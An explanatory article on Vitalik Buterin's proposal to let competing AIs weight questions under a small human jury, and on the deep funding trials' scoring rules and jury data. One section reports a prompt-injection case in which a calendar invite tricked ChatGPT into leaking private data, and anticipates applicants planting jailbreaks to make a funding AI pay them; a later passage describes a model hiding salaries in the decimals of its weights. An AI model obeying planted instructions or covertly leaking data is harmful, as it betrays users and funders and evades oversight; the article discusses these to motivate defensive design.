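# Distilled human judgment: Vitalik Buterin's proposal to let AIs compete and a small jury steer, and the deep funding trials

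## Why Buterin wants AIs to compete under human direction

Distilled human judgment is a mechanism for institutions that face far more questions than their members have time to consider. Any person or AI may submit answers to all the questions. A small human jury thinks carefully about a few of the questions, and the submissions that come closest to the jury's answers supply the answers to the rest. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the mechanism in 2024 and 2025, co-founded Ethereum, which Roberts (2026), in *Ethereum has long talked a big game*, ranks as the second-biggest blockchain. Ethereum is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in common, and it holds digital money and runs programs. Buterin's main application of the mechanism so far is deep funding, which divides money among open-source software projects according to how much each contributed to the others.

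Buterin starts from a problem familiar in DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), online groups whose members vote on how to spend a shared treasury or change shared software, usually with one vote for each token they own. One vote rarely changes a result, so few members think hard about theirs. Some don't vote, and low turnout makes the organisation easy to capture. Others copy an influencer, who then holds the power that voting was meant to spread. Frequent votes make these problems worse. In a post reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, he wrote that weekly decisions bring a month of excitement, but "over time willingness to participate, and even to stay informed, declines". Members can hand their votes to delegates, but Buterin (2024), in *From Prediction Markets to Info Finance*, warned that this brings back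 centralisation.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A program relies on packages that other people wrote, called its dependencies, and those packages have their own dependencies. Buterin complained that Ethereum's schemes for paying these people tend to become popularity contests, in which contributors have to market themselves on social media. People who maintain packages that few users notice do badly in such contests. Paying them fairly would mean asking, for every dependency, how much of the credit for a package belongs to the one it relies on, and no electorate will answer thousands of these questions.

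### From info finance to deep funding

His first answer came out of prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% will buy below 60 cents and sell above it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains, a trader wants to do neither only when the price matches the probability, so the price can serve as a forecast. Buterin published his essay in November 2024, days after the US election had made the betting site Polymarket famous, and argued that elections were only the first use. He proposed a wider discipline, "info finance", in which people start from a fact they want to know and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024).

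One of his examples already contains distilled human judgment. Suppose a community trusts a slow and expensive process, such as a careful panel. Following a suggestion of the economist Robin Hanson, Buterin would open a small subsidised market on each question, in which traders bet on what the panel would decide if asked. The panel would rule on only 0.01% of questions, which the organisers might pick at random or by trading volume, and its verdicts would settle the bets on them. On the rest, the community would act on the market price. Traders who forecast the panel well make money, so over time prices in the cheaper market should come to track the panel's decisions. Buterin borrowed the word "distilled" from machine learning, where engineers distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it.

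That version gives traders little reason to correct errors if the organisers cancel all bets in the markets the panel never reaches. A trader who spots a $10 error would collect one time in 10,000, so the error is worth a tenth of a cent on average. Raising the stakes ten-thousandfold would restore the average incentive but tie up a great deal of money. Buterin's other suggestion was to settle the unjudged markets on whichever answer the average price is closer to. That pays traders promptly, but for guessing what other traders will do.

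Buterin was counting on AIs to take part for less money than people would. A skilled human will not study a question for a few dollars, but he thought that with AI one might get "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume". AI forecasting has since improved enough to make this plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that by July 2026 the best systems scored around 31 on a scale where the top professional forecasters score 36. Those scores measure predictions of world events, though, and predicting a panel's opinion about software is a different skill.

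In December 2024 Buterin announced deep funding in a post on X. Deep funding kept the rarely used human process but changed what the competitors do. Each submitter now gives a weight to every link in a map of software dependencies, instead of trading question by question, and a jury then spot-checks some of the links. This largely repairs the incentive, because a submitter who builds a good method applies it to every question at once, and whichever questions the jury answers will test it. The jurors' task also became more concrete, since they compare two projects' contributions to a third rather than judging what a project is worth to the world.

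The third text, the February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, turned this into a general design. Buterin imagines a list of a million questions, of which the jury answers perhaps a hundred. The questions might concern credit for a project, which posts break a forum's rules, or which accounts belong to real and distinct people. Humans put in only a few hundred bits of information by his estimate, and the design is meant to make each of those bits a good one.

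### How futarchy differs

Buterin presents distilled human judgment as a relative of futarchy. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* recounts that Hanson proposed futarchy in 2000. Under futarchy, people vote on goals, expressed as a measurable quantity, M, and bet on how to achieve them. For each decision, traders bet on which option will be chosen and on the value of M under each option.

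In a hypothetical example, a DAO has voted to maximise its number of users, and M is that number in thousands. Traders put the chance that the DAO adopts plan A at 40% and plan B at 60%. A claim that pays M dollars if the DAO adopts A, and nothing otherwise, trades at $24, and the matching claim on B trades at $33. Dividing each price by the chance of its plan gives 24 / 0.4 = 60 and 33 / 0.6 = 55. Traders therefore expect 60,000 users under A and 55,000 under B, so the DAO adopts A.

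Both schemes give the hard work to competitors and a simpler task to people, but futarchy judges the competitors against a later fact, such as a count of users, while distilled human judgment uses the jury's considered answers because no such fact will be available. In futarchy, nobody learns whether the 55 was right, because the DAO did not try plan B, and traders may wait a year for their money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* lists that delay among the usual objections, alongside manipulation and people betting for policies they like, and notes that Hanson has answered them. A jury can report within weeks and can judge any item on the list. Of the two schemes, only distilled human judgment can divide credit, since no later measurement will show how much of Ethereum's success belonged to a given library. However, its result can be no better than the jurors.

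### Why not put one AI in charge

Buterin objects to giving one capable model the members' wishes and control of the treasury in institutions that have to last. He concedes in the 2025 essay that this much simpler plan will be good enough for many purposes, but he thinks lasting institutions need credible neutrality, an idea from his January 2020 essay in Nakamoto. A mechanism is credibly neutral if a large and mutually suspicious public can see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. He gave four rules for building such a mechanism, and in 2025 he judged that a language model satisfies none of them.

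1. Do not write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. Training fills a model with preferences about both. Buterin points to research in which leading models valued lives in Pakistan well above lives in the United States.
2. Make the code open and its execution publicly verifiable. A developer can publish a model's weights, but nobody can read in them what the model will favour.
3. Keep it simple, because every extra parameter is a place to hide a privilege. By Buterin's estimate a language model contains tens of billions of bits of complexity, about as much as all American law.
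4. Do not change it too often, because each change gives insiders a fresh chance to help their friends. Models go out of date within months.

The fourth failure is probably the most serious in practice. If an organisation run by an AI model has to replace that model every few months, whoever chooses the replacement controls the organisation.

Buterin would instead keep the rules fixed and simple and let the AIs be players. He compares this to a market economy, where property law is fairly crude and the intelligence comes from the entrepreneurs. The mechanism's designer does not need to know whether a full list came from one model, a swarm of them or a person with a spreadsheet. The rules don't have to change even if the players are opaque and biased and new ones appear every month.

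The jury is harder to reconcile with credible neutrality. Buterin's example of a mechanism that is not credibly neutral is a government that appoints a committee to distribute $1 billion among cancer researchers, and a jury selected by the organisers closely resembles that committee. In the same essay, however, he criticises "neutrality maximalism" and accepts imperfectly neutral mechanisms for problems that nobody can yet solve neutrally. The jury can therefore be defended only by comparison, because a jury that answers a hundred questions under published rules has less room for favouritism than a committee, or a model, that decides everything, though how much less depends on who picks the jurors.

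In September 2025, Buterin added a security argument. Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, had shown that an attacker who knew only a victim's email address could send a calendar invitation with hidden commands that tricked ChatGPT into handing over private data. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Buterin concluded that if an AI allocates funding, applicants will plant jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) wherever it might read them, along with "gimme all the money". He again recommended an open market of models with a human jury behind it. ForkLog reports that he expected such problems to be fixed quickly if there were a variety of models and rewards for submitters and outsiders who caught them.

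Random checks alone would not deliver that. If a project hides a command in its documentation to inflate only its own weight, a jury that samples a hundred items in a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of checking that weight. Buterin's September version addresses this by letting anyone call for a check, and a rival who notices the odd figure has a reason to do so. A scheme without this feature loses most of the protection.

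### Incentive smoothing

Buterin claims a further benefit he calls incentive smoothing, which combines two properties whose names he takes from cryptography. Diffusion means that no single decision by the voters has a large effect on any one party. Confusion means that it is hard to work out in advance how a decision will affect a given party. His real-world example is the rule of law. A company has much less reason to bribe a legislature that passes general rules, which separate officials and courts then apply, than one that decides whether to give it $200 million.

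Deep funding has the same structure. A juror who compares two libraries affects their funding only indirectly, by slightly shifting the standing of the full lists that set every project's weight. A bribe to that juror therefore buys a small and uncertain change. But submitters can still manipulate the weights directly. A submitter who also maintains a library can raise that library's weight in their own list, and the jury will probably never check that entry. If the rest of the list is excellent, its high standing will give the false entry influence over the funding.

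Confusion also creates a problem that Buterin does not dwell on. If nobody can trace how the jury's answers led to a project's payment, a maintainer who receives too little cannot find out why. This can happen even when the rules are simple enough to inspect, as credible neutrality requires.

### Sudoku and the jury

Buterin uses sudoku to explain how a little human effort can steer a lot of machine effort. The puzzle is hard to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. In his proposal, humans check the solutions that AIs produce.

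This comparison does not hold for questions of credit. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, and two people who do so will agree. No similar test exists for the claim that a cryptography library deserves 12% of the credit for a program. To judge that figure, a juror has to learn what the library does and how hard it would be to replace, which is the same work as producing the figure. Comparing two libraries is easier than naming a percentage, but it still requires judgment. The mechanism spares the jury 999,900 questions, but the hundred it does see are no easier to answer.

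A good reply is that the jury defines the standard rather than discovering it. Similarly, a court that awards damages for a ruined reputation sets the sum, which did not exist before the ruling. The 2024 essay already took this approach, with traders forecasting the verdict of a process whose authority the community had accepted in advance. On this view, the right weight for the library is whatever the jury would have said after careful thought, so submitters have something definite to predict.

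The reply successfully defends the mechanism but limits what anyone can claim for it, because an "accurate" list is then one that resembles the jury's judgments, including its mistakes. If jurors overrate projects whose names they recognise, submitters who learn to do the same will score best, and the mechanism will repeat the jury's error across the entire list. The reply also depends on the jury having a settled view, since submitters have little to predict where jurors disagree widely.

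### Many submitters, few models

The other premise is that open competition protects against the bias of any one model. That holds only if the submitters differ, and Buterin has given reasons to doubt that they do. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) describes a world with perhaps twenty models "that really are more like three of them", where even the open-source ones mostly learn from the outputs of the others and everyone uses the same data.

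A standard formula shows how quickly this erodes the benefit. Suppose n lists are equally unreliable, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two lists have correlation ρ. The plain average of the lists then has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging twenty lists cuts the variance to a twentieth of a single list's variance, σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to about a third, so averaging twenty lists reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones. Adding more submitters barely helps, because the variance cannot drop below ρσ².

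Giving more weight to the lists that best match the jury does not correct a bias that all the lists share. If every list gives a well-documented library twice the credit the jury would, so does every weighted average of those lists. A submitter who notices the shared error could correct it, and Buterin's open market rewards that correction, but only if the jury's sample happens to expose the error. Someone who runs such a scheme should therefore look at how closely the full lists agree where the jury has not checked, because close agreement there may mean only that the submitters asked the same model.

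### What he has said in 2026

Buterin has since extended the argument from funding to collective decisions in general. In a post on X on 9 February 2026, he returned to mechanisms such as prediction markets, decision markets and quadratic voting (in which each additional vote on the same issue uses more of a voter's budget than the last). According to erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he sees them as beautiful in theory but held back by limited human attention. He wants to try them again because he thinks language models can remove that limit by scaling human judgment.

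A week earlier he had sketched an example of his own, reported in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026). Speculators would bet on which writers or artists a small, selective DAO would admit as members. The speculators would do the searching, and the members' decisions would settle who was right, much as a jury's decisions do in deep funding.

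Later that month he proposed giving each member of a DAO a personal AI agent that learns the member's views and votes accordingly, with no jury involved. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* presents this as a way to amplify people's thinking without giving AI authority over them. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, accepts his diagnosis of low turnout and concentrated power but wants people to cast their own votes, with cryptographic protection. The disagreement is substantive because distilled human judgment uses a jury's answers to test the AI's output before anyone acts on it, and personal agents have no such test if members never read what their agents vote for.

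That same February he also objected to a developer's autonomous agent, arguing that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces his post, which says that doing so currently means generating slop instead of solving useful problems. His own mechanism does not keep that distance especially short, since people answer perhaps one question in 10,000, although they do so before any money is paid out.

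## How a few jury answers decide thousands of weights

Distilled human judgment has six steps. Organisers write the questions, ask the jury a sample of them, collect full lists, score each list against the jury's answers, combine the lists that fit best, and pay the submitters.

### The questions and the jury

Some lists of things to score are easy to write. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a LessWrong post by the leader of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, describes a contest to find fake accounts in which entrants scored crypto wallets between 0 and 1. More than 10,000 hand-labelled wallets took the place of a jury's answers. The post also proposes a contest to predict which posts on X will get a community note, a correction that users write and vote on. Notes take five hours on average to appear, and good predictions might cut that to 30 minutes by letting reviewers see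 the likeliest posts first.

Questions about credit take more work because someone has to map the dependencies before anyone can weigh them. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta report in *Deep Funding* that maintainers complained the maps left out core dependencies or included too many irrelevant ones. Niemerg writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that he started with 13,099 pairs of a project and a possible dependency, then had an AI agent search each project's code for signs of real use, which left 5,314 pairs. A dependency dropped at this stage gets no money, whatever the jury would have thought of it, so whoever writes the list has some control over the funding. Yeung and colleagues propose letting anyone add a dependency by posting a deposit, which that person loses if the dependency doesn't rank among the top 128 for its project.

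Buterin leaves the organisers to choose who sits on the jury. The people who know a software library best have often worked on it or on a rival, while outsiders have less at stake but also know less. Yeung and colleagues suggest mixing specialists with generalists and giving priority to answers both groups agree on. They also consider having analysts investigate a project and separate judges decide.

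The organisers must also decide whether jurors may choose their own questions. Free choice lets jurors stay with what they know, but it also lets them pick questions where their friends have something to gain. Random assignment prevents this, but many jurors will then have to judge projects they have never used. The jury app for GG24 (the 24th round of Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme for Ethereum projects) combines the two methods. Niemerg explains that each juror picks the three repositories they consider most valuable, and the app adds seven at random, any of which the juror can swap for another random one. Because of the jurors' own picks, more comparisons involve the repositories at the top of the list, which receive most of the money.

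Whichever way the organisers choose, submitters should not know which questions the jury will answer. If they know, they can work hard on those and guess the rest.

### Why jurors compare

In deep funding, a juror sees two projects, says which deserves more credit, and gives a multiplier for how much more. Buterin argues for such local, comparative questions by citing a well-known experiment about birds. In *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay for nets over oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. Respondents read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year were at risk, and their answers came to $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

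A hundred times as many birds raised the price by a tenth. Each respondent saw only one version of the question. Someone who saw the first and last versions side by side would probably have noticed that one problem was a hundred times bigger. Asking for a library's share of the credit for Ethereum invites the same mistake, since a juror may say 2% whether the library has 50 rivals or 5,000. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) adds that pairs are more practical, because a juror can concentrate on one pair but would have to invent dozens of meaningful weights at once for a whole list.

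The multiplier brings back some of the original difficulty, because jurors asked "how many times more?" must also choose a number with no obvious scale. The trial's jurors could answer anything from 1 to 1,024, and they used that range very differently. The organisers considered asking only which project deserved more. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they kept the multiplier because they feared that without it the money would spread too evenly and favour projects that split their code into several repositories. If no juror can say that one project matters fifty times as much as another, three mediocre repositories may well receive more money in total than a single excellent one.

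### Scoring a full list

Suppose a juror says that project a deserves m times as much credit as project b, and a full list gives them the weights w_a and w_b. The list's score is

Σ (ln(w_a / w_b) − ln m)²,

where the sum runs over all the jury's comparisons and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better, and a list that reproduces every multiplier scores zero. According to one entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a thread of write-ups from a 2025 contest, the organisers there used the average instead of the sum, which ranks the lists in the same order.

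The logarithms make overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally. If the juror says 10, a list that implies 20 and a list that implies 5 are both wrong by a factor of two, and each adds (ln 2)², or 0.48, to its score. Without logarithms the squared errors would be 100 and 25, so submitters would do better to guess low. The order in which the juror saw the two projects doesn't matter either, because reversing the pair only changes the sign inside the bracket, which squaring removes.

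For example, suppose the jury says that A deserves twice as much as B, and B twice as much as C. List P gives A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its first ratio is right, but it makes B worth 3 times C, so its score is (ln 3 − ln 2)² = 0.16. List Q gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its ratios are 1.33 and 1, both too small, so it scores 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. A cautious submitter who gives all three equal weights does even worse, scoring 0.96.

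Squaring lets one extreme answer outweigh many moderate ones, which is a serious drawback. In the same thread of write-ups, Gasquez recomputed the contest's weights, leaving out one juror at a time. Leaving out a juror who had made just 17 of the 407 comparisons changed the projects' scores by 34% on average. Leaving out any other juror changed them by no more than 5.5%.

Huber loss limits this effect. Call the error on one comparison r = ln(w_a / w_b) − ln m, and choose a threshold δ. The penalty is then

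- r²/2 if r is between −δ and δ;
- δ × (|r| − δ/2) if it is further out.

Huber loss grows with the square of an error up to a threshold δ, and linearly beyond it. An answer's pull on the result therefore stops growing once its error reaches δ, whereas under squared loss it keeps growing with the error.

The choice between squared error and Huber loss can make a large difference. Niemerg reports that one juror valued Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, at 999 times as much as Remix, a tool for writing code in it. Suppose three jurors compare these projects and answer 2, 2 and 999. On a log scale, the ratio that minimises the squared error is the geometric mean, about 15.9. With Huber loss and δ = 1, the best ratio is about 3.3, because Huber loss limits the influence of the 999.

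According to Yeung and colleagues, in autumn 2025 the organisers used Huber loss for a prediction market that they ran alongside the contest, but kept the squared rule for the contest itself. Entrants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describe Huber loss as the rule for the later contest too. It seems the better default with a small jury, but it reduces the influence of extreme answers whether a juror typed a big number carelessly or is right that one project matters 999 times as much as another.

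Huber loss can also produce results that don't look sensible. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez notes that it gave 30% of the weight to the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum, a share that jurors found unreasonable. He adds that the choice of formula greatly affects what projects and submitters receive, and that the organisers need a clearer process for who chooses it and why. I think this matters even more if the organisers choose the formula after seeing the answers, since they could then set δ to decide who wins.

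Submitters can also learn the jury's preferences by trial and error. One GG24 entrant started from nearly equal weights and concentrated them in steps, and each step improved the score. The best version gave Solidity alone about 37% of the weight. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the sample of jury answers instead of understanding the projects, so organisers need to hold back some of the jury's answers for the final scoring, as they did in 2025.

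### Combining lists and paying for them

Buterin's design uses the mix of lists that best fits the jury's answers, rather than only the list with the best score. Each list gets a share, and the shares add up to 1. A project's final weight is the sum of its weight in each list multiplied by that list's share. In the example, the best mix is roughly 77% P and 23% Q.

| List | A | B | C | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | Score |
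|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 77% P, 23% Q | 0.554 | 0.3 | 0.146 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 0.007 |

The mix fits more than twenty times better than P alone, because P gives C too little and Q gives it too much.

The shares also set the rewards. *Distilled Human Judgment* describes a $30,000 prize pool in which a submission that makes up 30% of the mix earns 30% of the money. Under this rule, P's submitter would receive $23,100 and Q's $6,900. Q is a much worse list than P, but it earns a share because it corrects an error in P. Submitters therefore have a reason to look for errors in the other lists, which is useful if most of those lists come from similar models.

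Sending the same list twice earns nothing extra. If P's submitter sends a second copy, P still makes up 77% of the best mix, and the two copies split the same $23,100. When prizes go to the top places on a leaderboard, a second copy can earn more. Yeung and colleagues say the earlier contests gave people an incentive to enter several models and collect on whichever turned out to be accurate.

Someone who knows nothing about the projects could, however, take the whole prize by sending several different lists. The jury's two answers imply weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If each of three lists gives nearly all the credit to a different project, mixing them in about those proportions matches the jury exactly. The mixing rule would get those proportions from the jury's answers. This needs about as many lists as there are projects, so a limit on entries would stop it, provided that one person can't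 enter under many names. More generally, a mix of many lists can fit a few jury answers very well and still be no good on questions the jury never saw.

### Paying for a check

If a project fools the AIs into inflating a single weight, the jury's sample will probably miss it, so Buterin would let anyone pay to have the jury check a suspicious item.

Yeung and colleagues include a version of this in their design for a prediction market. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can pay for the jury to evaluate it, and the jury's figure can then override the market's. They expect few people to use this option, because the threat of a check should discourage manipulation. The power to override matters because a jury answer that was only added to the scoring formula, as one comparison among hundreds, might hardly change the weight that someone had paid to correct.

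It is less clear who would pay. GG24 had $350,000 to divide among 98 seed repositories, the projects credited directly for their contribution to Ethereum. If one of them inflated its weight by a percentage point, it would gain $3,500 and the other 97 would lose about $36 each. Hardly any of them would hire a panel of experts to recover so little. The procedure probably needs a reward for successful challengers, perhaps from the money the manipulator would have received, and a fee high enough to deter people from challenging every rival.

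### Passing credit down the graph

Deep funding uses the same method to set the weights in a dependency graph. The weight on the link from X to Y is the share of the credit for X that belongs to Y, and the weights under X add up to 1. The first contest had three levels, according to the project's website, *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*. Submitters had to weigh 34 seed repositories against one another, decide how much of its credit each one should keep, and divide the rest among more than 5,000 dependencies.

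A project's originality score is the share it keeps for its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2, since its developers built it on Google's Chromium, and Solidity 0.8, since it aims to rely on little else. Solidity would then pass the remaining 0.2 to its dependencies. Jurors using the GG24 app score each project directly, without a second project to compare it with, so the problem from the bird example applies here too.

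To find what a distant contributor deserves, one multiplies the numbers along each path that leads to it and adds the paths together. Buterin's example divides the credit for the ideas behind Ethereum. One of the contributors is libertarian thought about minimal or absent government, which reached Ethereum by two routes:

- The cypherpunk movement, which promoted privacy through cryptography, gets 0.205 of the credit for Ethereum's ideas. It passes on 0.6 of that to its own influences, and libertarian thought gets 0.173 of what it passes on.
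- Bitcoin's monetary philosophy gets 0.195 and passes on 0.648, of which libertarian thought gets 0.201.

The total is

0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.047,

so libertarian thinkers would receive about $4.70 of a $100 donation.

Money for software is divided the same way. In an example from *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network, has a weight of 0.1, so it is allocated $35,000 of the $350,000. Its originality score is 0.8, so it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share the other $7,000. A library with a quarter of the weight among those dependencies would get $1,750, plus any money it receives through other projects.

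Originality scores need particular care because each one affects everything beneath it. If the jury had given go-ethereum 0.6 instead of 0.8, go-ethereum would lose a quarter of its money and each of its dependencies would get twice as much from it. Errors along a path also multiply, so if all three numbers on a path are 50% too high, the library at the end gets 3.4 times what it should. Errors on different paths may partly cancel for a library that many projects use, but not for an obscure package with a single user.

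### Judging on private data

So far the submitters have worked from public information, but many institutions would want judgments based on records they can't publish. *Distilled Human Judgment*, for instance, describes a hypothetical company whose executives let competing models advise on which departments to fund and whom to promote. The evidence for such decisions is in personnel files and internal messages, which the company would have to give to every submitter in an open contest.

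Buterin proposes that submitters send in the AI itself instead of its answers. The organisers would run it in a sealed computing environment, for example on a chip that hides its memory even from the machine's owner. The AI could read the private records there, and only its answers would come out. A small jury could see the same records after promising to keep them confidential.

The drawback is that only AIs could take part, not human experts or teams of people and AIs, because nobody can seal off a person who has read the files. The AIs also could not search the internet or ask a specialist without risking a leak. A dishonest submitter might still leak data through the answers, by building a model that hides a few salaries in the last decimal places of several thousand weights. Organisers could reduce that risk by rounding the weights and publishing only the final mix.

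## Getting reliable answers from a small jury

The organisers of deep funding's first trial collected 611 comparisons from 51 jurors between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. Thirty jurors made 402 comparisons of seed repositories, and the other 21 made 209 comparisons of those projects' dependencies. Daniel Kronovet (kronosapiens), who had volunteered to help design the jury's questions, published an analysis of the comparisons in August 2025.

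### How often two jurors agreed

Because there was no known truth to check the jurors' answers against, Kronovet took the pairs that exactly two jurors had judged and counted how often both preferred the same project. They agreed on 63% of 60 pairs of seed repositories and 89% of 28 pairs of dependencies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 51% to 74% for the seed repositories and 73% to 96% for the dependencies. They should probably be a little wider still, because the same jurors appear in several pairs. The dependency jurors clearly agreed more often than they would have by chance, but the seed repository jurors may have barely done so.

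The agreement rate between jurors understates each juror's reliability. Suppose one project in every pair really deserves more credit, and each juror independently picks it with probability p. Two jurors then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.76. A majority of three such jurors would be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of five about 90%. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If some are obvious and others are a matter of taste, extra jurors won't settle the latter.

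The trial collected few repeated judgments of this kind. Gasquez found that the 407 comparisons released to contestants covered 321 different pairs, of which 252 were each judged by only one juror. Where several jurors had judged the same pair, they were unanimous 58% of the time, close to Kronovet's figure.

The 89% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of it probably came from questions that didn't need a jury. Kronovet attributes it to the variety of the dependencies, which ranged from critical libraries to small scripting utilities. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later took over the collection of jury answers, describes the same variety as a defect. The lists were full of build tools and test libraries, and he calls comparing them with essential software absurd. Anyone choosing between a library that keeps the network in agreement and a package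 that formats code will pick the library.

Kronovet also looked at thinking time, because the designers had disagreed about whether a juror should spend five seconds or ten minutes on a pair. The median was 2.8 minutes for seed repositories and 1.3 for dependencies. Longer thinking did not visibly help, and he suggests asking jurors for more and faster decisions. The evidence for that is thin, because he inferred the times from the gaps between votes, which include typing, and jurors may well have spent longer on the harder pairs, which would hide any benefit. An organiser could test this by giving a time limit to randomly chosen jurors. GG24's organisers instead told jurors that a few well-explained answers were worth more than many without reasons.

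### Why the published counts differ

Accounts of the trial give several different totals, but an organiser's reply beneath *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* clears up most of the confusion.

| Comparisons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 611 | Seed repositories and dependencies, up to the end of March 2025 |
| 407 | Seed repositories only: the answers used for training and public scoring in the contest |
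| 628 | Seed repositories only: the 407 plus answers held back for the final ranking |
| About 650 | Niemerg's rounded total for the first phase, from 45 jurors over nine months |
| 700 | Seed repositories only, apparently including answers still in reserve |

The 611 and the 628 are close only by coincidence, since a third of the 611 are comparisons of dependencies. Niemerg doesn't break down his total.

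### Multipliers that don't add up

Niemerg and Kronovet report similar levels of disagreement among jurors, though Niemerg's summary of the trial sounds much gloomier. Niemerg reports that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. Kronovet reports 63% agreement on seed repositories, which means 37% disagreement.

The median multiplier jurors gave was 5, meaning that one project deserved 5 times as much credit as the other. When Niemerg fitted a single set of weights to all the comparisons, the median ratio between the two projects being compared was only 1.8. He concludes that jurors overstate differences roughly threefold, perhaps because they have no idea what a reasonable multiplier is.

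Disagreement could produce most of that gap without any exaggeration. Suppose 72% of jurors say that A deserves five times as much as B, and 28% say the reverse. Two jurors picked at random will then disagree 40% of the time, as in the trial. On a log scale the opposing answers largely cancel, and the fitted ratio is

5^(0.72 − 0.28) ≈ 2.0,

which is not far from 1.8, even though every juror may have meant exactly what they said. An organiser can correct a shared exaggeration by shrinking all the multipliers, but shrinking them does nothing about jurors who disagree over which project is better.

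Better evidence of a problem with the numbers is that some jurors' own answers don't multiply out. Gasquez describes jurors who rate A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, which implies that A is 6 times C, but then rate A at only 2 times C. He found no juror who contradicted themselves about the order of three projects. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the median juror compared 12 of about a thousand possible pairs and had few chances to contradict themselves.

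The trial's jurors also could not see how their answers would affect the funding. The juror who rated Solidity at 999 times Remix helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding after Niemerg reconciled the jurors' answers. The juror may have wanted that, but the old app did not show that it would happen. The jury's answers also gave the repository of Ethereum proposals (EIPs) a 30% share, which jurors then found unreasonable, as Gasquez noted. The choice of formula contributed to that share too. When one contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* fitted 374 of the comparisons with squared error instead of Huber loss, the repository's share was 17%.

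When jurors reject the total that their comparisons add up to, it's unclear whether to trust the comparisons or their judgment of the total. Showing jurors the resulting weights and letting them revise their answers would at least reveal which they stand by.

### Ready for wider use, or too noisy?

Kronovet concludes that comparing pairs is ready for use at a larger scale. Gasquez calls the jurors' comparisons inconsistent, noisy and low in statistical power. Both can be right, because Kronovet mainly asked whether jurors' choices contain any signal, while Gasquez wants weights good enough to divide money.

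A rough calculation shows how far apart those two standards are. The contestant who found the weights for the 45 repositories that best fit the 374 comparisons still had a mean squared error of 4.22 on the log scale. Its square root is about 2.05, so these weights typically missed a juror's answer by a factor of e^2.05, or nearly 8, though extreme answers push this figure up. Each repository appeared in about 17 comparisons. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the typical error by √17, which leaves a standard error of about 0.5. The 95% margin is then roughly a factor of 2.7 in either direction, so a project that should receive $10,000 might get anything from $3,700 to $27,000.

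Data like that can separate the most important projects from the least important, but it can't fairly determine what two projects in the middle of the list should be paid. GG24 made this harder by raising the number of seed repositories to 98. When the organisers reported on their progress, they had 200 comparisons of these, so each repository had appeared about four times on average. In a write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant who signs as David, evidently Gasquez, calls the jury's signal "even sparsier and weaker" than before.

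Gasquez's suggested remedies include dropping the multiplier, filtering out unreliable jurors, and basing the results on a few well-tested pairs. The last seems the most promising. Having five jurors judge each of 80 pairs would take 400 answers, about as many as the contest's 407, and organisers could then tell a real consensus from one person's opinion. But most projects would appear in only a few pairs, so the submitters' lists would have to supply nearly all the detail, as Buterin intended.

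### What Verdict changed

Niemerg built Verdict, the jury app for GG24, between October and December 2025. Jurors see each pair of repositories alongside AI-written summaries of what both projects do and how widely people use them. They also see an AI's suggested answer, with a multiplier and a short explanation. They can skip a pair and return to it later. The summaries were the most popular feature, and several jurors used them to judge projects they might otherwise have skipped.

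Two of Niemerg's ideas failed. He wanted each juror to name the least valuable repository, to fix the bottom of that juror's scale, but people found this uncomfortable and would have had to read the whole list first. He also wanted jurors to find a project about as valuable as a given one, because close comparisons are the most informative, but searching the list for one was harder than judging a random pair.

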